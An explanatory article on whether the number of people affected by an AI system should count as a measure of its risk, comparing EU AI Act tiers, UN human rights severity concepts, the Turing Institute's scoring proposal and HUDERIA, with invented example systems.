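# The number of people affected as a measure of AI risk

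## What a risk tier is and what a head count can measure

Artificial intelligence ranges from spam filters to software that helps run power grids, and few lawmakers want to put the same duties on all of it. Many AI laws and company policies therefore use risk tiers, which are classes of AI systems, the models inside them or the firms that develop them, with heavier duties for the higher classes. Some of these rules assign tiers partly by head count, meaning any number of people used as a measure of risk. For example, a service with many users may have duties that a small one does not, or a law may apply its strictest provisions only to harms that would kill more than a certain number of people.

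Regulators and scholars disagree about how much that number should matter. Some would count people, while others look first at how badly each person is hurt, set thresholds in deaths and dollars, or combine several criteria. The disagreement is partly about values, but it also comes from loose wording, because "the number of people affected" can refer to several different numbers.

### Why regulators sort AI into tiers

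The best-known tiered law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which uses tiers to keep its rules in proportion to risk. *Recital 26* of its preamble, in the European Commission's online edition, calls for rules whose type and content fit the "intensity and scope of the risks". *Risk levels*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states that the higher the risk, the stricter the regulation.

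Accounts of the Act usually list four tiers, as *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* does. The Act bans some practices, regulates high-risk uses tightly, requires transparency in limited-risk uses and leaves minimal-risk uses largely unregulated. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall count only three tiers in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), because legal scholars have argued that "limited risk" is not a separate level. In both schemes, the bottom tier is by far the largest. The Bundesnetzagentur expects the vast majority of AI applications to present no particular risks, and its examples include spam filters, customer service chatbots and personalised product suggestions.

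Sorting AI systems into tiers takes less work than judging each one separately, and it also commits people in advance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines tiers as categories based on expected harm that specify beforehand which precautions and responses will apply. A developer who has written down what counts as unacceptable will find it harder to relax that standard once a product is ready to ship. In the paper's example, a 1% chance of a serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, while for a relatively insignificant harm, 85% might be acceptable and 95% not. Where to set these limits is a political choice, and the paper observed that frontier AI companies were making it themselves where regulators had not stepped in.

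### Risk as likelihood and severity

*Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Below, likelihood means the probability that a harm happens in a stated period, such as a year, and severity means the overall size of the harm if it does happen.

The definition does not mention numbers of people. The European Parliament's earlier negotiating text, which the policy database Digital Policy Alert reproduces, came closer. It separately defined "significant risk", partly by the ability to affect an individual, "a plurality of persons" or a particular group. The final Article 3 does not define that term. The Act also does not explain how to combine likelihood with severity. The most familiar method is to multiply them and add up the results over all possible outcomes, which gives the expected harm,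 but Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method of calculation in the Commission's impact assessment or in its later guidelines.

Under this definition, a head count can be relevant to severity, since a harm to a thousand people is plausibly larger than the same harm to one. It can also be relevant to likelihood. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the probability of harm depends on the event an assessor has in mind. A single interaction with an AI system usually has a low chance of hurting someone, but the chance that at least one interaction does so during the year is much higher, because it accumulates across users and over time.

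Suppose that one conversation in a million with a chatbot leads to a serious injury. A service that handles 1,000 conversations a year then has about a 0.1% chance of causing at least one such injury in a year. A service that runs the same software but handles 10 million has a chance above 99.9%, and would cause about ten injuries a year on average. An assessor who reports only the risk per conversation will miss this difference. An assessor can also make the opposite error of counting the same people twice, by using the number of users to raise the yearly likelihood and then multiplying by it again when estimating severity.

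### Gravity, scope and reversibility

Severity also has several parts. Human rights lawyers divide it according to the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a standard of conduct for companies that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the commentary to Principle 14, the severity of an impact depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character".

The official guide to the Principles, the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), explains each term:

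- Scale is the gravity of the impact: how badly it hurts an affected person.
- Scope is the number of individuals whom the impact affects or will affect, including people whom it reaches late, as pollution can.
- Irremediability is any limit on restoring those people to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Money counts only so far as it can do that. A refund restores a customer whom a shop has overcharged, while compensation for a wrongful year in prison does not give the year back.

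The word "scale" can mislead readers from technology or business, where doing something "at scale" means doing it for very many people. The AI Act also uses this everyday sense. Its definition of systemic risk, the risk peculiar to the most capable general-purpose models, refers to a model's reach and to harmful effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain". In the UN's vocabulary, that breadth is called scope, while scale means how grave a harm is, so a harm of great scale may have a single victim. "Gravity" avoids the confusion, and the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a guide to assessing AI systems against human rights, notes that risk assessors sometimes use it in place of "scale".

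The meaning of "severity" also varies between sources. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) applies the UN's terms to the testing of AI models, but it defines scale as the severity of the potential harm, whereas the UN treats scale as only one part of severity. The paper also adds likelihood as a separate factor. It leaves remediability out of its measurements of a model's output because the chance of repairing a harm depends on the organisation that uses the model. For example, a newspaper editor may catch a false sentence before it is printed, while a system without an editor would send the same sentence straight to the reader.

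Under the UN's guide, an impact can be severe because it is grave, widespread or irreversible. It does not have to be all three, although the guide notes that graver or more widespread harms are often harder to undo. The number of people affected is therefore one component of severity in this tradition, but a harm that affects few people can still be severe. The guide gives the example of a company with fewer than ten staff that trades minerals from a conflict area where mining is linked to human rights abuses. Such a company has a very high human rights risk profile whatever its size.

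### Four kinds of head count

The UN's definition of scope still leaves open which people to count. In AI rules and risk assessments there are at least four candidates.

A system's reach is the number of people or businesses that use it, whether or not it harms any of them. Companies tend to know this number, at least roughly, because they keep accounts and sell licences.

The number of people exposed to a system includes everyone it makes decisions about and everyone a failure could affect. Many of them may never use the system. For example, a job applicant whose CV goes through an automated filter is exposed to it, even though the employer is the user.

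The number of people harmed includes those who actually lose money, health, freedom or something else of value. Before the event, it can only be forecast. The number of people killed is the narrowest of the four counts, and people disagree least about whom it includes.

These groups overlap only partly. Raman and colleagues tested five language models on writing news about Donald Trump's false claim, made in a September 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. If a newsroom published a model's uncritical version of the claim, the users would be a few journalists, but everyone who read the article would be misinformed. The worst of the harm would probably fall on Haitian immigrants, including those who never saw the article, whom a count of readers would leave out.

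Risk assessors also switch between counts, sometimes within a single scale. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. On the five-point scale for physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties, which can include injuries, but "severe" was measured in deaths, up to 1 million, and "catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths. The scale also had dollar thresholds and verbal descriptions for harms such as the collapse of democracy, and Saeri and colleagues concede that the entries at a given level might not be equivalent.

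### Three jobs for a head count

How a rule uses the number matters as much as the choice of number. A head count can decide who is covered at all. For example, a legislature may exempt every service below some number of users, so that small firms need not comply. The UN Guiding Principles, by contrast, apply to all enterprises regardless of size, though they let a small firm meet its responsibility by simpler means.

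A head count can also set the tier for those the law already covers. The AI Act uses it this way for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the thresholds for identifying models with systemic risk may take account of the number of users a model may affect. The Commission can also designate further models individually, using criteria that include the number of business users and end users, the training data and the model's autonomy.

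The number of people affected can also matter after something has gone wrong, when an incident is reported. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, one death or serious harm to one person's health is enough to make a malfunction a "serious incident". A malfunction also qualifies, regardless of how many people it affects, if it causes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Act defines a "widespread infringement" by the number of countries affected, requiring harm to the collective interests of individuals across several member states.

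Coverage and tiers depend on how many people a system reaches or might hurt, so a regulator can apply them on the day a product launches. Incident reporting depends on what has already happened, so there is no contradiction in a law that requires a report after one death but reserves its top tier for systems that might kill thousands.

### Four invented systems

Four invented systems illustrate the differences. None of the figures is an estimate for a real product.

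System A is a shopping recommender with 40 million users. It steers them towards slightly more expensive goods, which costs each user about €2 a year, or €80 million in total.

System B is a parole tool that scores 600 prisoners a year for a single parole board. Because of its errors, the board wrongly holds 30 of them for an extra year.

System C controls a power grid and has one user, the grid operator. Each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting power to 3 million people. Real blackouts can kill, but this example assumes no deaths to keep the comparison simple.

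System D is an AI model that its developer has not released. Only 500 of the company's staff use it. Each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that it contributes to a million deaths in some unspecified way.

| System | Users | People exposed | People harmed per year, on average | People killed per year, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shopping recommender | 40 million | 40 million | 40 million | 0 |
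| B: parole tool | 1 (the board) | 600 | 30 | 0 |
| C: grid controller | 1 (the operator) | 3 million | 3,000 | 0 |
| D: unreleased model | 500 | at least 1 million | 10 | 10 |

The averages for C and D spread a rare event over many years. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of cutting off 3 million people averages 3,000 people a year, and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a million deaths averages 10 deaths a year.

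Ranked by users, A comes first and D a very distant second, with B and C tied for last. Ranked by people exposed, C rises to second and B falls to last. D's rank by exposure is uncertain. If nobody can tell in advance who the million victims would be, everyone who might be among them is exposed, which could be most of the world's population and would put D ahead of A. Ranked by people harmed in an average year, the order is A, C, B, D. Ranked by deaths, only D registers.

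Applying a cut-off to each of these orderings puts different systems in the top tier. A cut-off of more than a million users would include only A, while a cut-off of a million or more people exposed would include A, C and D. A cut-off of 1,000 people harmed in an average year would include A and C, and a cut-off of one death in an average year would include only D. The parole tool, which takes a year of freedom from each of 30 people annually, stays below all four cut-offs.

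The column for people harmed also depends on which year is counted. In an ordinary year C and D harm nobody, so B ranks above both. In a year when the worst happens, C harms 3 million people and D kills a million, so B drops to last.

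## The case for counting people

The parole tool falls below every cut-off, but supporters of counting can accept this counterexample because they do not need the number of people affected to be the only measure. They need it to be informative about risk and to take regulators less effort than a full judgement of each system.

### Equal worth

If every person matters equally, a harm to 60 people is worse than the same harm to 30. Suppose a second parole board buys system B and, because of the system's errors, wrongly holds another 30 prisoners for a year. Anyone who rates the two-board case as no worse than the one-board case gives the additional 30 prisoners no weight.

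The argument assumes that the harms being compared are equally serious, equally likely and equally repairable. It does not settle whether taking €2 from each of 40 million shoppers is worse than taking a year of freedom from each of 30 prisoners, since that would mean adding up harms of very different sizes, which some philosophers reject. But regulators often compare similar systems. Two customer service chatbots, or two CV filters, can go wrong in roughly the same ways, and the biggest difference between them may well be how many people they affect.

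### Shared faults and rare errors

Software adds another reason to count the people affected, because one model can repeat the same error across many decisions. Among an employer's 200 recruiters, one may undervalue applicants who took time off to raise children, while another may not care, so an applicant rejected by the first has some chance with the second. If the employer replaces all 200 with one model that marks down career breaks, every such applicant faces the same error. Applying again does not help, and neither does applying to rival employers if they license the same model.

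In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the European Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) base their argument for counting users on this kind of repetition. Their examples include a chatbot that argues against AI regulation whenever someone raises the subject, one that uses gender stereotypes in its stories, and one that gives misleading answers about climate change. One such conversation hardly matters, but the same slant repeated across millions of users could shift public opinion, even if the model is not an advanced one.

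Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. They expect such harms to be less severe than those from a model that could help someone build a weapon, but much more likely, and "almost certainly materialising right now". They base this on hypothetical examples and did not measure any change in users' opinions. Their argument is good evidence that some effect exists, but weak evidence of how large it is.

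Rare errors also add up, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that causes a serious injury in one conversation in a million. Each conversation has a 0.999999 chance of ending without one. If conversations are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.999999 raised to the power of the number of conversations, which shrinks quickly as use grows.

| Uses per year | Chance of at least one injury | Injuries per year, on average |
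|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 |
| 100 million | practically 100% | 100 |

After a few million uses, the chance of at least one injury is close to 100% and can barely rise further, while the average number of injuries keeps growing. A regulator who asks only whether a serious injury is likely would put services with 10 million and 100 million uses in the same tier, although the larger one injures ten times as many people.

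This calculation assumes that each use carries a separate risk, which is not true if one fault affects every use. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that the model contains a hidden fault that would injure a different person on each of the 10 million uses. The chance of any injury that year falls from near certainty to one in a million, but the average is still ten injuries a year, because a millionth of 10 million is ten. Expected harm therefore depends on the amount of use whether errors occur separately or all at once, and an assessor can rely on that without knowing how the model fails.

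### A number that outsiders can check

A company can look up how many users a system has, and an inspector can audit that number. But to judge how serious the harm could be, an assessor has to know what people use the system for, who depends on it and how a mistake would affect them, and two careful assessors can disagree.

Röttger and colleagues describe a way to count the users of general-purpose models. A company that offers a model through a website or app would count the registered users who sent it more than a set number of requests in a month. Most companies probably track this already. Each would report a monthly total for every model it offers, and the authority would add up the totals across companies and compare the result with a threshold.

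A threshold based on the number of users also spares small operators, who can quickly see without a lawyer that they fall below it. Röttger and colleagues preferred it to a test based on staff or revenue because a very small company can serve a great many people. They expected a few companies to serve most users, and many others to serve few users each. If so, a reporting threshold in the thousands of users would cover only hundreds of companies, and the regulator could adjust it to capture, for example, 90% of all use. For the models themselves, they had in mind a threshold in the millions. The EU's Digital Services Act already takes a similar approach, placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

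These were expectations, since there was very little public information on how many people in the EU used a given model. Röttger and colleagues suggested starting the reports several months before setting the thresholds, so that the authority could see the real distribution first.

### Adding people to gravity in the Turing proposal

A measure of risk can combine the number of people affected with other factors. In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) gave the number a fixed weight alongside the gravity and likelihood of harm. They wrote the proposal at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and submitted it to the Council of Europe in September 2021. Early in a project, the team would score each harm its AI system might cause and use the scores to decide how much scrutiny the system needs.

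The team first scores the gravity of the harm, assuming the worst case for an affected person. It then scores the number of "affected rights-holders", meaning everyone the system would affect directly or indirectly over time if the project grew as its makers hoped. This is closer to a count of people exposed than to a count of users. The two scores together give the severity of the harm. Finally, the team scores likelihood.

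| | Lowest score | Second | Third | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Moderate or minor: 1 | Serious: 2 | Critical: 3 | Catastrophic: 4 |
| Affected rights-holders | 1 to 10,000: 0.5 | 10,001 to 100,000: 1 | 100,001 to 1 million: 1.5 | Over 1 million: 2 |
| Likelihood | Unlikely: 1 | Possible: 2 | Likely: 3 | Very likely: 4 |

The total runs from 2.5 to 10. A total of 5 or less means low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high.

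System A, the shopping recommender, costs each of its 40 million users about €2 a year. The harm is minor (1 for gravity), affects more than a million people (2 for numbers) and is very likely (4 for likelihood) because it happens every year. The total is 7, or high risk. System B, the parole tool, scores 4 for gravity because the catastrophic level explicitly includes loss of individual freedom. It scores 0.5 for numbers because it assesses 600 prisoners a year and would take almost 17 years to leave the lowest band. Wrongful detention also happens every year, which adds 4 for likelihood. The total is 8.5, or very high risk.

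The parole tool ranks above the recommender, although the recommender affects more than 60,000 times as many people in a year. The head count still affects the recommender's score. It would score 5.5, a moderate risk, if it had only 5,000 customers, but it would still score 7 with 400 million because the scale has no band above a million. The parole tool is in the top tier however many people it assesses. If it spread to other countries and assessed over a million prisoners, its score would rise to 10 but its tier would stay the same.

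The same pattern holds for every combination of scores. Working through the proposal's numbers gives these tiers:

| Gravity plus likelihood | Up to 10,000 people | 10,001 to 100,000 | 100,001 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 4 | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| 5 (system A) | Moderate | Moderate | High | High |
| 6 | High | High | High | Very high |
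| 7 | High | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| 8 (system B) | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |

The number of people can move a harm up by one tier at most, and in some rows by none. Leslie and colleagues intended this, describing the number as a "crucial but supplementary weight" and giving gravity and likelihood twice its weight. They add the scores instead of multiplying them because the categories are roughly logarithmic, with each step up representing a multiplication of the underlying quantity. In the middle of the scale, ten times as many people add half a point and one step of gravity adds a full point, so a step of gravity is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in people. Going from minor to catastrophic adds three points, twice the most that the number of people can add. A minor harm therefore always scores lower than a catastrophic harm of the same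 likelihood, however many people each affects.

The parole tool's score depends more on how a team interprets the probability of harm than on any head count. The tool wrongly holds 30 of the 600 prisoners it assesses, or 5%. A team that rated the chance that each prisoner would be wrongly held, instead of the chance that anyone would be, might choose "unlikely" and arrive at 5.5. That would drop the tool two tiers, to below the recommender. The proposal has teams rate how probable it is that the harm will occur, which favours the higher score but does not rule out the other reading. The proposal also mislabels a serious and likely harm to up to 10,000 people as high risk, although the scores add up to 5.5, which is moderate.

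The tier affects how much a team has to do. For a moderate risk, measures aimed at specific problems may be enough if experts and the people concerned agree. High and very high risks both call for full diligence and for involving affected people throughout the project, and a very high risk also raises the question of whether anyone should tolerate it at all. The recommender's developers therefore couldn't rely on targeted measures alone, purely because they have 40 million users.

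Leslie and colleagues also use the number of people affected as a separate trigger. If a system could affect more than 100,000 people for ten years or longer, and harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law is at least possible, they recommend a complete human rights impact assessment and an oversight board that represents those people. A system that affects fewer people does not meet this trigger, however grave the possible harm. For example, a parole tool that assesses 600 people a year would take more than 160 years to assess 100,000.

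### Reach in the EU AI Act

The Turing proposal was only advice, but the EU AI Act makes reach part of binding law, though its role is weaker than it first appears. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* sets out two ways a general-purpose model can be classed as a model "with systemic risk".

One way for a model to enter the tier is to have "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the model stays in the tier unless the Commission agrees.

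The other way is for the Commission to decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, taking into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five describe the model itself: the number of its parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), its training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results on tests of capability. The sixth is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The seventh is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no threshold.

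A model that passes 10^25 operations belongs in the tier unless its provider can show otherwise, but passing 10,000 business users meets only one of seven criteria and has no further effect unless the Commission decides to designate the model. The 10,000 figure also counts businesses with access. One may build the model into a product for millions of people, while another may register and never use it.

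The Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether reach alone could be enough for a model to count as presenting systemic risks. Recital 111, in the European Commission's edition, says that a model should count if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But Article 3 limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the Act allows the Commission to consider reach, and they proposed it as one criterion among others. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, instead emphasises that the Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability.

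The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, did not change any of this. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives Annex XIII in its original wording, and the AI Act Service Desk's version, which marks amended passages, marks none in Article 51. The Commission can update both the annex and the thresholds without a new law. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February listed a review of the computation threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to put aside.

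The think tank CERRE (2025) warned that the computation threshold may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the threshold, and the Commission had not committed to updating it. These problems help the case for counting users, if only by comparison. Training computation is also a stand-in for something harder to measure, and it doesn't measure whether anyone uses the model. A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could still become one of the most widely used in Europe, and reach is the criterion most likely to bring it to the Commission's attention.

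### Whether a rough filter is enough

An obvious objection to counting people is that it measures exposure at best, not harm. Forty million people can use a spellchecker without anyone getting hurt. Röttger and colleagues propose an even narrower measure. They assume that the authority will know nothing about what people discuss with a chatbot, so asking for a recipe counts the same as asking about chest pains. They leave out people who only read a model's writing or receive its decisions, because otherwise almost every internet user would count. They also set aside the use of models in places such as hospitals and power grids, where the setting may matter more than the number of users.

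Defenders of counting reply that a first filter only needs to be roughly right. A tax office can audit the largest companies first because their errors involve more money, even if it doesn't believe they cheat more than others. The audit then establishes whether there was an error. Similarly, a user threshold can determine which systems get a closer look, and reviewers can then judge whether those systems are harmful. If the filter picks out a harmless system, the result is some paperwork. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can also ask for a reassessment after six months.

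The reply works only if the closer look is aimed at the right harms. Röttger and colleagues checked this against the third draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models, the latest version when they wrote. The four types of systemic risk it singled out all came from advanced capabilities. Some of its duties, such as protecting a model from theft, would do little about a biased chatbot. Others were general enough to be useful, because a provider's mandatory risk report could cover tests for bias as easily as tests for dangerous abilities. Röttger and colleagues also cautioned that widening the tier might draw a regulator with limited staff away from the most capable models.

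The reply is also a much better defense of false alarms than of misses. System D, the unreleased model, has only 500 users, and the parole tool has one. A user threshold low enough to catch the parole tool would exempt no one.

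## The case for putting gravity and rights before numbers

Most people would want someone to check a system that helps decide who stays in prison, even if only one parole board uses it. One explanation is that a right belongs to each person separately. If the board wrongly holds one man for a year, it cannot excuse the mistake by pointing out that it judged 599 other prisoners correctly.

People who take this view can agree that 60 wrongful detentions are worse than 30. But they reject the idea that a harm must affect a minimum number of people before a regulator takes it seriously. They look first at what a system does to a person, then at how many people it affects, for example to decide which of two equally grave problems to deal with first.

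### Degrees of interference with a right

Rights are hard to sort into tiers, because a court usually decides only whether someone has violated them. Risk assessors do work with degrees, but they tend to measure what is easy to measure, such as lost money and injuries. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, try to combine the two approaches. They accept that a right is either violated or not, but argue that interference with a right ranges from ordinary social contact to outright violation, and that assessors can and should measure it.

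Their example is privacy. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them there interferes more, filming them in their living room through an open window is worse, and filming them in the toilet is among the most intense interferences possible. Each case has one victim, so counting victims does not distinguish between them. Measuring financial or medical loss may not either, since the victim may lose no money and stay healthy.

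European courts already grade interferences with rights by seriousness. In a 2020 ruling on communications data, which Malgieri and Santos cite, the EU's Court of Justice held that judges must measure how serious an interference is and check that the public interest behind it is important enough to justify that seriousness.

Malgieri and Santos assess severity from three angles: what the law indicates about how serious a breach is, how serious the people affected and wider society consider it, and what it changes in people's lives. The legal assessment has five parameters:

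- any ranking of breaches in the law itself
- whether anyone can reverse the breach
- how long it lasts or how often it happens
- its scope, which includes geography and the number of people it could affect
- whether it breaks several laws at once

An assessor rates each parameter low, medium or high and then judges the case as a whole, because the paper rejects a purely arithmetical total. The assessor considers likelihood later, partly because they have to know what might happen before estimating how probable it is.

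This method is harder for regulators to audit than counting, since two inspectors could reasonably disagree about how a community perceives being watched. The law also still uses numbers in places. Malgieri and Santos note that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, includes the number of people affected among the factors that determine how serious an infringement is.

Effects on rights are also hard to put into units. Gasiola and colleagues report that the European Commission, in its impact assessment for the AI Act, found it impossible to quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts do sometimes award money for violations, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay one man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data outside the EU. But free expression and a fair trial have no standard monetary value, so Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking interferences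 from less to more severe, perhaps with a coarse scale.

Multiplying the gravity of a harm by the number of people affected requires knowing how much worse one harm is than another. An assessor who knows only that filming someone in the toilet is worse than staring at them in a crowd cannot work out how many stares would be equally bad. The assessor can still compare harms by gravity and use the number of people affected to separate harms of the same rank.

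### Sorting by use in the EU AI Act

The AI Act avoids much of this case-by-case judgement by sorting systems by use. Article 5 bans nine practices outright, by the European Commission's count, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The newest ban covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament.

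The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act have no minimum number of victims. Under Article 5(1)(b), for instance, a system that exploits someone's vulnerabilities is illegal if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to "that person or another person".

The next tier down is high risk. Article 6(1) covers AI used as a safety component of a product, or as the product itself, when EU law already requires an outside safety check of that product. Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III, a closed list spanning eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A document from the Council of the EU describes these as uses that Parliament and the Council have assessed as posing a high risk, so lawmakers judged each kind of use once, for systems of every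 size.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, describe a system's intended purpose as the "only relevant determinant" of whether the list in Annex III covers it. Adding a human reviewer does not change that purpose, so the system stays on the list. The provider also has to classify the system before putting it on the market, when there are normally no users to count.

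In the European Commission's examples on elections, the number of people affected does not determine whether a system is high-risk. An AI application that recommends a party to voters by comparing their views with party positions is high-risk even if few people use it. Software that only scans and tallies ballots is not high-risk, although it could process millions of votes in a national election. The high-risk list covers systems intended to influence how people vote or how an election turns out, and counting ballots correctly is not meant to do either.

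Of the four invented systems, the parole tool would probably be high-risk, because Annex III includes tools that assess whether a particular person will reoffend. If it relied on profiling alone, it might be banned. The grid controller would be high-risk if it served as a safety component of the electricity supply. The shopping recommender is not on the list, so its 40 million users do not affect its classification. System D, the unreleased model, is not listed either, because its developer has not given it a listed purpose. The two systems that Annex III would cover have a single user each.

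The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. Companies also have longer to prepare than they once expected. The European Commission gives these new dates, which the Digital Omnibus introduced:

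| Systems | Original date for high-risk duties | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay, the European Parliament explains, was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late.

### The exemption for minor tasks

A system on the list can still escape the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm. In the European Commission's draft, that depends entirely on the task. The system must be intended to do at least one of these things:

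- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging errors in it
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions

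Providers assess their own systems, but the Commission wants them to read these conditions narrowly. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their reliability or their performance at work.

The number of people affected doesn't determine this exemption either. Software that files a million visa documents into fixed folders could be exempt, while a tool that labels the documents of 50 applicants "useful" or "less useful" does more than a narrow procedural task, because the label can affect the decision. The European Commission adds that there is no separate assessment of how much risk a system poses. A provider therefore cannot get an exemption by showing that very few people will encounter its product.

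### Numbers in changes to the list

The number of people affected does matter when the Commission considers changing Annex III, which it is supposed to review every year. *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition, allows a use to be added only if it falls within one of the annex's eight areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

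To compare the risks, the Commission must consider how widely people use a system or are likely to use it. Article 7(2)(f), in Springlex's edition, also requires the Commission to consider the potential extent of the harm, especially its intensity and its ability to affect "multiple persons" or to affect a particular group disproportionately. The software company Securiti summarises other criteria, including the amount and sensitivity of the data, how autonomously the system acts and whether it has already caused harm.

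Article 7 attaches no weights or thresholds to these criteria. The Commission could add a use that gravely affects a small minority, because disproportionate harm to one group can count in place of harm to many people. It could apparently also add a use that affects each person less but reaches far more people, if it judged the overall risk equivalent.

But the Commission can use this power only for systems in the eight areas, however many people they affect. Ordinary shopping is not one of those areas, so the Commission could not add the shopping recommender even if it had 400 million users. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

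### Severity before likelihood

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach, in which an assessor judges how severe a harm would be before asking how likely it is. Under this approach, a regulator sets a severity threshold and estimates likelihood only for systems above it.

Assessing severity before likelihood can change which systems a regulator examines. Suppose a regulator scores severity from 0 to 100 and looks further only at harms that score at least 50. One system has a 0.1% chance of causing a harm with a score of 90, and another has a 50% chance of causing a harm with a score of 2. A regulator who multiplied likelihood by severity would get an expected harm of 0.09 for the first system and 1 for the second, and would worry more about the second. The severity-first regulator would examine only the first and would not estimate the second's likelihood.

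The paper's main evidence is Article 5. A calculation of expected harm could rate a very severe but extremely unlikely harm as mild, yet the Act bans some practices regardless of their probability. For example, it generally forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places because of the effect on people's rights. Some other bans, including the one on exploiting vulnerabilities, mention probability, but Gasiola and colleagues treat this as a second step after severity. In their reading of Annex III, lawmakers likewise listed uses with severe effects first, then used Article 6(3) to exempt those that pose little risk.

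This reading fits the text, but it is an inference from the Act's structure. Lawmakers could have arrived at similar lists by estimating each practice's expected harm or by political bargaining. The Commission's draft guidelines also fit the second step poorly. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that a listed system may leave the high-risk tier if it is unlikely to interfere with rights, but the draft exempts only the four kinds of minor task. If the final version keeps that rule, likelihood will matter even less in classification than they suppose.

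They think the Act weighs a system's purpose and the cost of regulating it, as well as the severity of the harm. This helps explain why employers may use emotion recognition for medical reasons. But they hold that if a system affects the recognised core of a right, the harm always outweighs the purpose.

In the UN's vocabulary, severity includes the number of people affected as well as the gravity of the harm, so a regulator that puts severity first could still let a small harm to millions meet the threshold. Gasiola and colleagues describe severity as the extent to which a system interferes with an individual's rights. Read strictly, that description leaves the number of people out of the first step.

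The order of the steps matters for small harms that build up. The paper gives the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly but together create a high risk. It discusses this build-up under probability, the second step. A regulator who judged the posts one at a time would dismiss each as too minor and might never reach that step.

### Few people or many in HUDERIA

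HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's guide to assessing AI systems, makes such cases harder to overlook because assessors have to consider scope as well as gravity. The Council's Committee of Ministers approved the methodology on 26 February 2025 and the first set of supporting materials, which list factors that can raise the risk, on 25 February 2026. The guide, which is not legally binding, was developed from the Turing Institute's proposal but omits its fixed scores.

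A team begins by working out whom the system could affect and how. If harm is unlikely or insignificant, the team can stop there. Otherwise it may consult the people affected, assess the possible harms in more detail and plan how to prevent or repair them. For each harm, the team considers probability and the UN's three parts of severity: gravity, scope and reversibility. The number of people affected is only one element of scope, which for the Council of Europe also includes how vulnerable those people are and how long the effects last, including effects on people in the future.

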